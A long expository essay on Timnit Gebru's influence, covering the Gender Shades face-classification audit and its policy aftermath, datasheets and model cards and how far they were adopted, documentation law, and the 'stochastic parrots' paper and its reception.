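# The influence of Timnit Gebru: terms, documentation standards, facial recognition and independent research

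## Timnit Gebru and the Gender Shades study of face analysis

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who works on the social effects of artificial intelligence. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford University, designed audio circuitry at Apple, and in 2017 completed a Stanford doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. She then held a postdoctoral post at Microsoft. From 2018 she and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team, until a dispute over a paper ended her employment in December 2020. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she still headed at the time of Democracy Now!'s August 2026 interview *Deep Unlearning*.

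Gebru produced almost all of her best-known work with co-authors. She published *Gender Shades* with Joy Buolamwini of MIT in 2018. "Datasheets for Datasets" and the model cards paper, which proposed ways to document datasets and trained models, first appeared the same year. The "stochastic parrots" paper, on systems that learn from very large amounts of text to generate more text, came out in 2021. Later, she and Émile P. Torres introduced TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of futurist ideologies. Most of this work belongs to the algorithmic harms agenda, which is research and advocacy on the damage that AI systems already in use do to particular groups of people, and on who is accountable for it.

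Claims about the influence of such work come in three strengths. In the strongest, someone adopted the work by name and cited it as a reason for acting. In the next, it was one cause among several. In the weakest, it only came earlier, and no record connects it to what followed.

### How the study worked

Gender classification software predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the face, whereas facial recognition matches a face image to an identity. Gender Shades tested only gender classification, and many people who later cited it missed the difference.

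Developers test face analysis software on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of photographs with known answers. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that the existing benchmarks were badly skewed, partly because most large collections included only faces that a detection program had already found. Faces that the program tended to miss were therefore left out. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that had served as the field's gold standard, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One recognition system's developers had reported 97.35% accuracy on it without breaking the result down by race or sex.

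Buolamwini and Gebru checked the skin tones in two more benchmarks themselves. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, which the US government had released in 2015 as a geographically diverse set, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classification. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six parliaments ranked high for their share of women, and the portraits were on government websites under permissive licences. They labelled skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale from dermatology, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Three annotators,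 including Buolamwini and Gebru, proposed labels, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decisions. Sex labels were based on names, titles and appearance, and were binary, like the software's output.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered to software developers. These are the shares of each group that the classifiers got wrong:

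| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's software misclassified the gender of about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women and one of 385 lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would have misclassified about half of each group. Face++ had its best score on darker-skinned men, which can happen when a classifier with two possible answers is biased towards labelling faces from that group "male". This bias raises its score on the men but causes more errors on the women.

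The last column is the figure a company would normally advertise, and it depends heavily on who is in the test. An overall error rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share. The parliamentary set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men, so for IBM:

0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1%

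Now keep IBM's four error rates and put in the shares of the Adience benchmark:

0.074 × 34.7 + 0.064 × 12.0 + 0.446 × 7.1 + 0.416 × 0.3 ≈ 6.6%

The second figure is only an illustration, because Buolamwini and Gebru did not run IBM's classifier on Adience, whose everyday snapshots are harder to classify than official portraits. In this illustration, the overall error rate nearly halves even though the software is just as inaccurate for darker-skinned women. Disaggregated evaluation addresses this problem by reporting the error rate separately for each group instead of one average.

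Image quality might have explained the higher error rates on darker-skinned women, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and consistent and the range of skin tones was the widest. The pattern held. Error on darker-skinned women was 23.8% for Microsoft, 33.1% for IBM and 36.0% for Face++, and Microsoft made no other errors. This result largely addresses the concern about image quality, but it does not establish why the classifiers failed. The companies had not disclosed their training data, and Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that dark skin might be associated with face shapes or styles of presentation that the data lacked.

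### What the vendors changed

The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before publication, and all three released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini reran the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), which Gebru did not co-author. Error on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and overall error had also fallen. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM responded fastest but did least well, with its gap falling from 34.4 points to 16.7. Amazon and Kairos, which the 2018 paper had not covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

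Gender Shades had its clearest effect on IBM and Microsoft, which both referred to the study when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had measured those two in 2017 and they may have been improving as well. IBM reported a new error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it had counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. The rate across all answers was 16.97%.

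*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provided a better test of cause and effect. It used photographs of 80 celebrities to test software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which earlier audits had not covered, on several tasks. On gender classification, the gap between the best and worst group was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai. On age estimation, which no one had publicly audited, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points. Some of that may reflect differences in the celebrities' ages between groups. But if the firms had been getting better at analysing faces in general, one would expect improvement on both tasks, so it looks as though they fixed what auditors had measured.

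### Whether the result carries over to facial recognition

The most serious objection to how people used Gender Shades came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition software. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that critics of facial recognition kept citing Gender Shades and one other study, although neither had tested facial recognition.

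A gender classifier sorts one photograph into one of two classes, while a recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to score how alike the faces are. If the score passes a threshold, the system declares a match. It can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two pictures of the same person (a false negative). Operators nearly always set one threshold for everybody. If the software tends to give strangers in one group higher similarity scores than strangers in another, that group gets more false positives, and raising the threshold to protect it means more false negatives for everyone.

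Grother and his colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On visa-type application photographs, these rates were highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men. False negative rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three. NIST reported that in searches of one face against a whole database, African American women had raised false positive rates, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

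The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, responded that in the same tests only four of 116 algorithms run on US mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. Both descriptions can be true, because a rate of 0.1% is a hundred times a rate of 0.001%, yet both are small. Whether the ratio or the level matters more depends on how many searches the police run and what happens to people the software wrongly identifies. In some investigations the system returns a fixed list of perhaps 50 candidates regardless of score, and then, as Grother and colleagues pointed out, the concern is the officer who chooses from the list.

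The objection is right that Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification rather than face recognition. They did not claim otherwise, and "Gender Shades" ends by calling for the same analysis of identification and verification. NIST's results also show group differences in recognition, often to the disadvantage of similar groups. The 34.7% figure is the rate at which one 2017 IBM product misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women, so it cannot be used to estimate how often police software names the wrong woman.

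The NIST team gave the gender studies as one of their reasons for the test, along with a Georgetown University report on police use and earlier work on recognition itself. This credits Gebru only indirectly, since the two gender studies in their reference list are Buolamwini's MIT thesis, also called *Gender Shades*, and the follow-up audit.

### City bans and company withdrawals

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco became the first major US city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. In the fact sheet *“Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance” & Facial Recognition Ban*, the bill's sponsor, Supervisor Peskin, cited "numerous research studies" on errors with women and people of colour but named none of them. Many speakers at a committee hearing brought up audits with the same finding, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition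 software* (2019). CapRadio's coverage (2019) mentioned a study that MIT researchers had published earlier that year, which fits the follow-up audit rather than Gender Shades, the paper Gebru co-wrote.

Gender Shades was one of several causes of San Francisco's ban on city use of facial recognition, and probably a minor one. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traced the policy to the false arrest of a driver, Denise Green, in 2014, after an error by a licence-plate reader. City voters had passed a privacy measure in November 2018. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Asian Americans Advancing Justice campaigned for the ordinance, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal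 reported that the supervisors hardly discussed the ban at the final meeting and talked instead about the burden of the other surveillance rules on city agencies.

Oakland, across the bay, is a better example of an official citing the study directly. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that the council president, Rebecca Kaplan, cited MIT's 2018 figure of 34.7% in arguing for a ban. Kaplan presented it as an error rate for facial recognition, the mistake that the NIST team would complain about. She also cited an ACLU test in which Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. The ACLU's test was more relevant to a decision about policing because it involved identification. According to Biometric Update's *Oakland moves closer to banning local agency use of facial recognition*, Oakland's police accepted that the city might prohibit live recognition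 but wanted to keep access to a neighbouring county's system for searching mugshots.

Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban in June 2020. The Hill connected the vote with the protests that followed the death of George Floyd, and Connecticut Public (2020) quoted the MIT figure of 35% beside a sponsor's remarks about racial bias and the surveillance of protesters. But the sponsors had filed Boston City Council's *Ordinance Banning Facial Recognition Technology in Boston* (2020) on 6 May, nearly three weeks before Floyd died, so the protests may have helped it pass but cannot have prompted it. The ordinance refers to lower accuracy on African American and on Asian American and Pacific Islander faces without naming a source. Gender Shades cannot have been the source for the Asian American part, because Buolamwini and Gebru grouped African and European politicians by skin type and reported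 nothing about Asian faces, which NIST's results do cover.

In the same month, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not allow police to use its product until Congress had regulated the technology. The nationwide protests then under way best explain why three rivals acted within days of each other. But the audits had already helped build pressure on the companies, and they seem to have been one cause of the withdrawals among several. Amazon shareholders had cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling the software to police, and in 2019 Gebru and other researchers signed a public letter with the same demand. IBM had also begun its retreat earlier, removing facial recognition from its public developer service in September 2019, as Raji and colleagues noted.

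### Accuracy as an argument for surveillance

Some opponents of facial recognition worried that vendors could respond to the study by making the software work on darker-skinned women and then selling it to more police forces. On the day of the San Francisco vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said that even without the errors, the technology could let governments track people in real time.

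Gebru came to hold much the same view, telling the *New York Times* in 2020 that facial recognition was then too dangerous for police and security work. Several bills before legislatures at the time would have made audits such as Gender Shades a condition for approving or suspending the technology. *Saving Face*, which Gebru wrote with Raji, Buolamwini, Mitchell and two others, warned against this. It argued that a bad result can justify stopping a system but a good one cannot justify deploying it, because a benchmark covers only a few groups and one task and leaves out the system's purpose. Its example was gender classification, which can harm transgender and non-binary people whether its answer is right or wrong, so closing the error gap may have been the wrong thing to ask for.

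They also described the drawbacks of correcting the imbalance. More balanced software needs more photographs of the people whom earlier collections left out, and those people seldom get a say. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to that use. One start-up made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for images of millions of citizens' faces. The auditors applied the same criticism to their own work. Their source had so few pictures of Black celebrities that a Black celebrity's photograph was twice as likely as a white celebrity's to end up in their test.

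This is a good reply to anyone who reads Gender Shades as a request for better surveillance, but it is a weaker defense of the 2018 paper taken alone. In that paper, Buolamwini and Gebru defined accountability as reporting performance by group and working to close the gaps, so a company could meet their definition by improving its scores while still selling to the police. They mentioned consent and redress but set them aside.

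### Where the law stands

San Francisco has kept its ban while loosening the rules around it. Under the city's Administrative Code as it stood in July 2024, city departments still could not obtain or use facial recognition, but the police could use other new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval. The ban does not cover private businesses, and the March 2025 code exempts federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The ban also does not bind federal immigration officers, though fear of what they might do with such tools was one of the arguments for it in 2019. Boston's ordinance lets police use evidence about a specific crime that came from a face surveillance system, so another agency could run the search. California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras, which EFF had counted among the gains of 2019, has expired after its three-year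 term.

The European Union regulates facial recognition according to how it is used. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from identifying people live in public places by their faces or other bodily traits. Exceptions allow police to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locate suspects in serious crimes. The prohibition does not cover searches of recorded footage, which are subject to separate conditions. It applies regardless of a system's accuracy, as does San Francisco's ban.

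## Datasheets and model cards, and how far they were adopted

Buolamwini and Gebru could not tell whether IBM's training photographs had caused its errors on darker-skinned women, because IBM had not disclosed the photographs, which was normal in 2018. Machine learning had no standard way of recording where a dataset came from, whom it covered or what uses it suited, so developers could easily build a product on unsuitable data without knowing it.

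In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed documenting datasets the way the electronics industry documents components. Every capacitor comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because capacitors that are identical in theory differ slightly, and the differences can disrupt a whole circuit. Gebru, a former circuit designer, and her six co-authors saw datasets as similar components, because a dataset's flaws carry over into any system trained on it. The analogy is imperfect because international standards for manufacture and testing support an electronic datasheet, whereas a dataset's creators describe their own work. Gebru and colleagues said that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains.

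### The questions in a datasheet

"Datasheets for Datasets" lists more than 50 questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance.

One question about composition is "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" The creators then give each group's share, so a developer would know before training if a set of faces was skewed. A question about collection is "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?" A creator who answers yes should reproduce the wording that people agreed to, and one who took photographs from the web would usually have to answer no. In answering "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?", a question about uses, creators can disclose limits that a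 stranger would not know about.

Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. The researchers opposed automating the answers for the same reason. Gebru and colleagues tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them through the other sections.

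### The parts of a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document to accompany trained models. Margaret Mitchell led the work, and Gebru was the last of nine authors. A model card has nine parts: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

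Developers also list out-of-scope uses under intended use. Under factors, they name the groups and conditions that could affect performance, then those they tested, and explain any difference. The quantitative analyses give results for each group and for combinations of groups, which makes the disaggregated evaluation used in Gender Shades a routine requirement. Developers also explain their choice of error measures. For instance, people who run a surveillance system want few missed matches, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms.

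The template requires much less detail about training data. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies might treat this data as proprietary, and in that case asked only for basic details, such as how the data were distributed across groups. One of their two sample cards, for a toxic-comment filter, describes the training data as proprietary and adds little more than the kinds of forum the comments came from.

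### A face dataset and a smile detector

Each paper includes a worked example about faces. Gebru and colleagues filled in a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, the mostly white and male benchmark that Gender Shades had criticised. Its creators gathered 13,233 images of about 5,700 people from news sites without telling anyone pictured. Under 2% of the people are aged 20 or younger. Gebru and colleagues answered "unknown" to the question of whether anyone had carried out an ethical review, and they advised against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement.

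The example also shows how much a datasheet depends on who fills it in. The dataset came out in 2007 with no figures on race or sex, and the datasheet could include them only because other researchers later had the faces labelled. Gebru and colleagues answered the question about possible harms by saying that the risk was minimal because the photographs were already public. That answer is hard to reconcile with Gebru's later criticism of IBM for reusing people's public Flickr pictures.

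Mitchell and colleagues wrote a card for a smile detector trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They recommended it for light uses such as picking out smiling photos and ruled out reading people's emotions, because the labels recorded how a face looked and not what the person felt. The detector's judgments that someone was smiling were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed real smiles more often in men than in women. The team warned that nobody had tested the detector by skin type, because CelebA had no such labels. The card's entry on training data only names CelebA, so readers would still need a datasheet to learn who was in the pictures or whether they had agreed to be included.

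### Adoption on Hugging Face

Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets internally by January 2020, according to the revised version of the paper. Other groups proposed similar documentation in 2018, including "data statements" for language data, a "nutrition label" for datasets, and IBM's "factsheets" for AI services.

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, was the largest adopter of the cards by name. Mitchell joined it in late 2021. Each model or dataset on the site can have a card, and the site supplies templates. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models there, traces the format to the 2018 paper.

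Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the site as it stood in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, or 42.8%, and those models drew 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections developers had filled in:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
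| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked. Those who did report test results tended to give a single figure for the whole test set, which defeats the main purpose of the original proposal. About 85% of the environmental sections were text that model-building software had inserted automatically. Researchers have since worked on generating model cards automatically, in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) and *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written cards. Automation would fill the gaps with little effort, but it would remove the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from people who create datasets.

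Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect use. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and did the same for 92 similar models that it did not change. In a batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In a batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday had hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the holiday also fell in the three weeks after the smaller batch received its cards. The result is inconclusive, and downloads are an odd measure of success because an honest card should discourage some people from using a model.

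Dataset cards showed a similar pattern in March 2023. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 58.2% of 24,065 datasets had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, leaving 7,433 cards with any content. Among datasets with a non-empty card, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

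Cards have since become more common. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, collected every public repository created on Hugging Face up to September 2026 and found card files for 66.4% of 3.03 million models and 71.1% of 1.03 million datasets. They did not check whether the files were empty. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that 99.6% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. How much a card contained depended on the company that wrote it and hardly at all on the model's popularity.

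Even where cards exist, many are incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) still lists training datasets, limitations and safety information among the major gaps on the site. Kapitsaki's analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards, cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, found that only 3.47% described the source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

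Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, came closest to testing Gebru's own questions. They checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets on four sites against a list drawn largely from the datasheets paper, in work they first presented in 2023. Very few datasets had more than half of the listed information. Past uses were documented for 95% of the datasets and unsuitable uses for 2%, and about 5% of the datasets about people had any information on consent. The requirements of each site's upload form made a large difference. Two of the sites had licence terms for every dataset, while Hugging Face had them for 48%. This suggests that creators will supply information when they have to, which is a fair argument for making documentation compulsory.

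### Conference rules and law

Conferences were among the first to adopt such documentation. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for dataset papers that required documentation and recommended datasheets as one of several formats. Some researchers take datasheets seriously, while others do the minimum. *dopanim* (2024), which introduced a dataset of look-alike animals, includes the completed questionnaire in its appendix and credits Gebru and her co-authors. The datasheet for *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of ways to instruct language models, has only the word "No" under the question about unsuitable tasks.

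Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act, which sets out the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, calls for "datasheets" that describe the training data, including their origin, selection, labelling and cleaning. The Act does not cite the 2018 paper, but the term and the list of topics are similar enough that the paper was very likely one of several sources. The provision has had little effect so far because the EU recently postponed the high-risk requirements to 2027 and 2028.

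Duties for general-purpose models took effect sooner, in August 2025. Providers must prepare technical documentation, usage information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two unless they pose a "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice includes a standard form covering the model's identity, training data and computing resources. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public bodies, rates models against those requirements. Most of the information in the form is for regulators and business customers, so the public gets much less than a full datasheet.

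Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted work. These are datasheet questions, but copyright lawsuits had already given legislators a separate reason to ask them, so the law is weaker evidence of Gebru's influence than Annex IV.

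### System cards and missing training data

Leading AI laboratories now release "system cards" with their most capable models. These are much longer than model cards and cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023 and acknowledged model cards as an inspiration. System cards added tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *EvalCards* (2025) explains that developers needed something new because the 2018 model card template predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety tests.

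Detail about training data largely disappeared. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that GPT-4's technical report covered safety work at length but left out the model's size, its computing budget and how OpenAI had built the dataset. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found gaps among downloadable models too. None of the sixteen notable releases it examined came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

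Secrecy is one explanation for the lack of documentation, and the "stochastic parrots" paper gave another. Developers who gather text from the whole web collect it faster than anyone can describe it, and past a certain size, no team can document it afterwards. The paper called this "documentation debt" and proposed that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much data as they can document. Software can fill in some of the missing documentation, for example by counting the languages in an old collection, but it cannot determine whether people consented. The proposal would have ruled out training sets as large as those the leading laboratories use, which is probably why they did not adopt it.

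Companies have sometimes published model documentation late or not at all. In spring 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. California has since passed a law that requires developers to disclose safety risks, but it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

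The broadest test of disclosure is an annual index of companies that make foundation models, the large models on which others build products. Its designers drew on the datasheets paper, among many others, in choosing what to score. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies usually disclosed tests of capabilities and risks, but training data was among the subjects they disclosed least. The fall in the average partly reflects stricter criteria (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) and the addition of several companies, but disclosure also declined. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, had revealed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but then stopped doing so.

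In Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru*, a June 2026 interview with *Scientific American*, Gebru called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy". She said researchers were not following basic practices, including "appropriate documentation" and not testing a model on its own training data. The index found that no company adequately discloses how far its training and test data overlap. Her judgement is fair for training data at the largest companies. Nearly every popular open model has a card, so it may seem too sweeping for the field as a whole, but she did say "appropriate", and the usual gaps are in the parts that she and her co-authors cared about most.

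### Documents and accountability

Some critics doubt that even complete documents would make anyone accountable. Chae and colleagues argue that a model card can inform people but cannot forbid a use, or settle whether the original developer or a firm that adapted the model is responsible for harm. Many of the safety sections they read warned that a model might produce harmful content but described no tests. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found something similar in the 1,394 cards on Hugging Face that mention the EU's AI Act. Of these, 1,129 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, usually a paragraph or less, and some passed the duty on to users.

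Mitchell and colleagues had conceded in 2018 that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creator, and that outside audits should accompany it. On their view, a card lets others check what a developer does against what it has said. If a company states that its smile detector cannot read emotions and then sells it to employers to do so, a customer or a court can use that statement against the company.

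This is a good reply, but it assumes that somebody checks the documentation and that a false or missing statement has consequences for the developer. Liang and colleagues pointed out that model cards are not peer reviewed. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models in the EU who do not meet their documentation duties.

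## The terms "stochastic parrots" and "TESCREAL"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to produce more of it, could be too big. Undocumented training data was only one of the problems they saw in these models. Most people who use the phrase "stochastic parrots" today are arguing instead about whether LLMs understand anything.

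Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, says she came up with "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). She has named two similar earlier phrases, the philosopher Regina Rini's "statistical parrot" and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "randomized parrots". Gebru's connection to the term is through the paper, on which she and Bender were joint first authors. Their co-authors were Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) also credited Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

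Gebru's exit from Google also contributed to the paper's fame. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced her out in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper's release. The press coverage that Bender collects on her web page *Stochastic Parrots* begins with three articles about the exit from that month, before the paper came out.

### What the paper argued

Language models were growing fast. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. Google's Switch-C reached 1.57 trillion parameters a year later.

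Bender and colleagues first cited an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best model design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. David Patterson and colleagues at Google argued later in 2021 that the estimate for that search was about 88 times too high. Bender and colleagues also made a point about fairness that depends less on the exact figure: people in the Maldives and Sudan would suffer early from climate change, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

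"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" then argued that a huge dataset can still lack diversity. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering could make a dataset even less diverse. The makers of one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another.

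Another complaint was that research effort was being wasted. Models were beating tests of language understanding, but the apparent understanding disappeared when researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions. Bender and colleagues thought this was inevitable because a language pairs forms with meanings, and the models had been trained only on the forms. Work on beating such tests took effort away from other approaches, including ones that would suit languages with little written text.

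The last part of the argument is about readers. They imagine a writer who means something even when there is no writer, which makes fluent errors hard to spot. In one case the paper described, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Bender and colleagues also worried that extremists could fill message boards with invented supporters, and that biased text would enter the training data of later models.

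The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from two statements in this part of the paper. The first is that nothing an LLM writes is grounded in an intention to communicate, "any model of the world" or a sense of what the reader is thinking. The second is that an LLM is a system for "haphazardly stitching together" forms of language from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine and "without any reference to meaning".

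### How the phrase spread

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", as Tyson recalls in *LLM?*. His point seems to be that if people also learn to speak by picking up patterns, the phrase does not separate us from the machines. Bender and colleagues had already argued in the paper that people use language to convey intentions to others whose minds they try to picture. The *New Yorker* ran a cartoon feature asking "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?" before the American Dialect Society made "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

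In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the "stochastic parrots" paper as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be dangerous. Gebru and her co-authors rejected the letter. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), the transcript of a public event, Gebru said their response had asked people to look at synthetic text polluting the supply of information, at exploited workers, and at uses of AI such as face recognition that leads to false accusations.

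Gebru and her co-authors did not welcome the letter's signatories as allies, although both groups wanted companies to slow down. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had warned about people mistaking machines for intelligent ones, and they thought the letter made this mistake when it warned about machines becoming too intelligent.

### Whether the phrase fits present systems

People use "stochastic parrot" to mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

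The "stochastic parrot" description of how LLMs produce text is partly right. A model still gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and software picks one, usually with some randomness. The word "haphazardly" fits less well, because developers now train models further after the text-prediction stage, rewarding answers that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that pass an automatic check. The resulting probabilities depend on which answers were rewarded as well as on what people wrote. Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system trained to predict text, which covers only the first stage of this training.

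The factual claim that the text rests on no model of the world has held up less well. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw a board, but the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that internal record, the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it used its representation of the board. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found a poorer representation in a model trained on New York taxi routes. It gave good directions, but its internal street map was full of impossible roads and it handled detours badly. It would be fair to call these models of the world partial and unreliable, but not absent.

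The 2021 paper accepted that models were overtaking rival methods on many tests, but added that they succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". It did not quite predict that LLMs will never be able to do very much, though many people also hear the phrase that way. Bender has since gone further, saying at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and comparing it to a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*.

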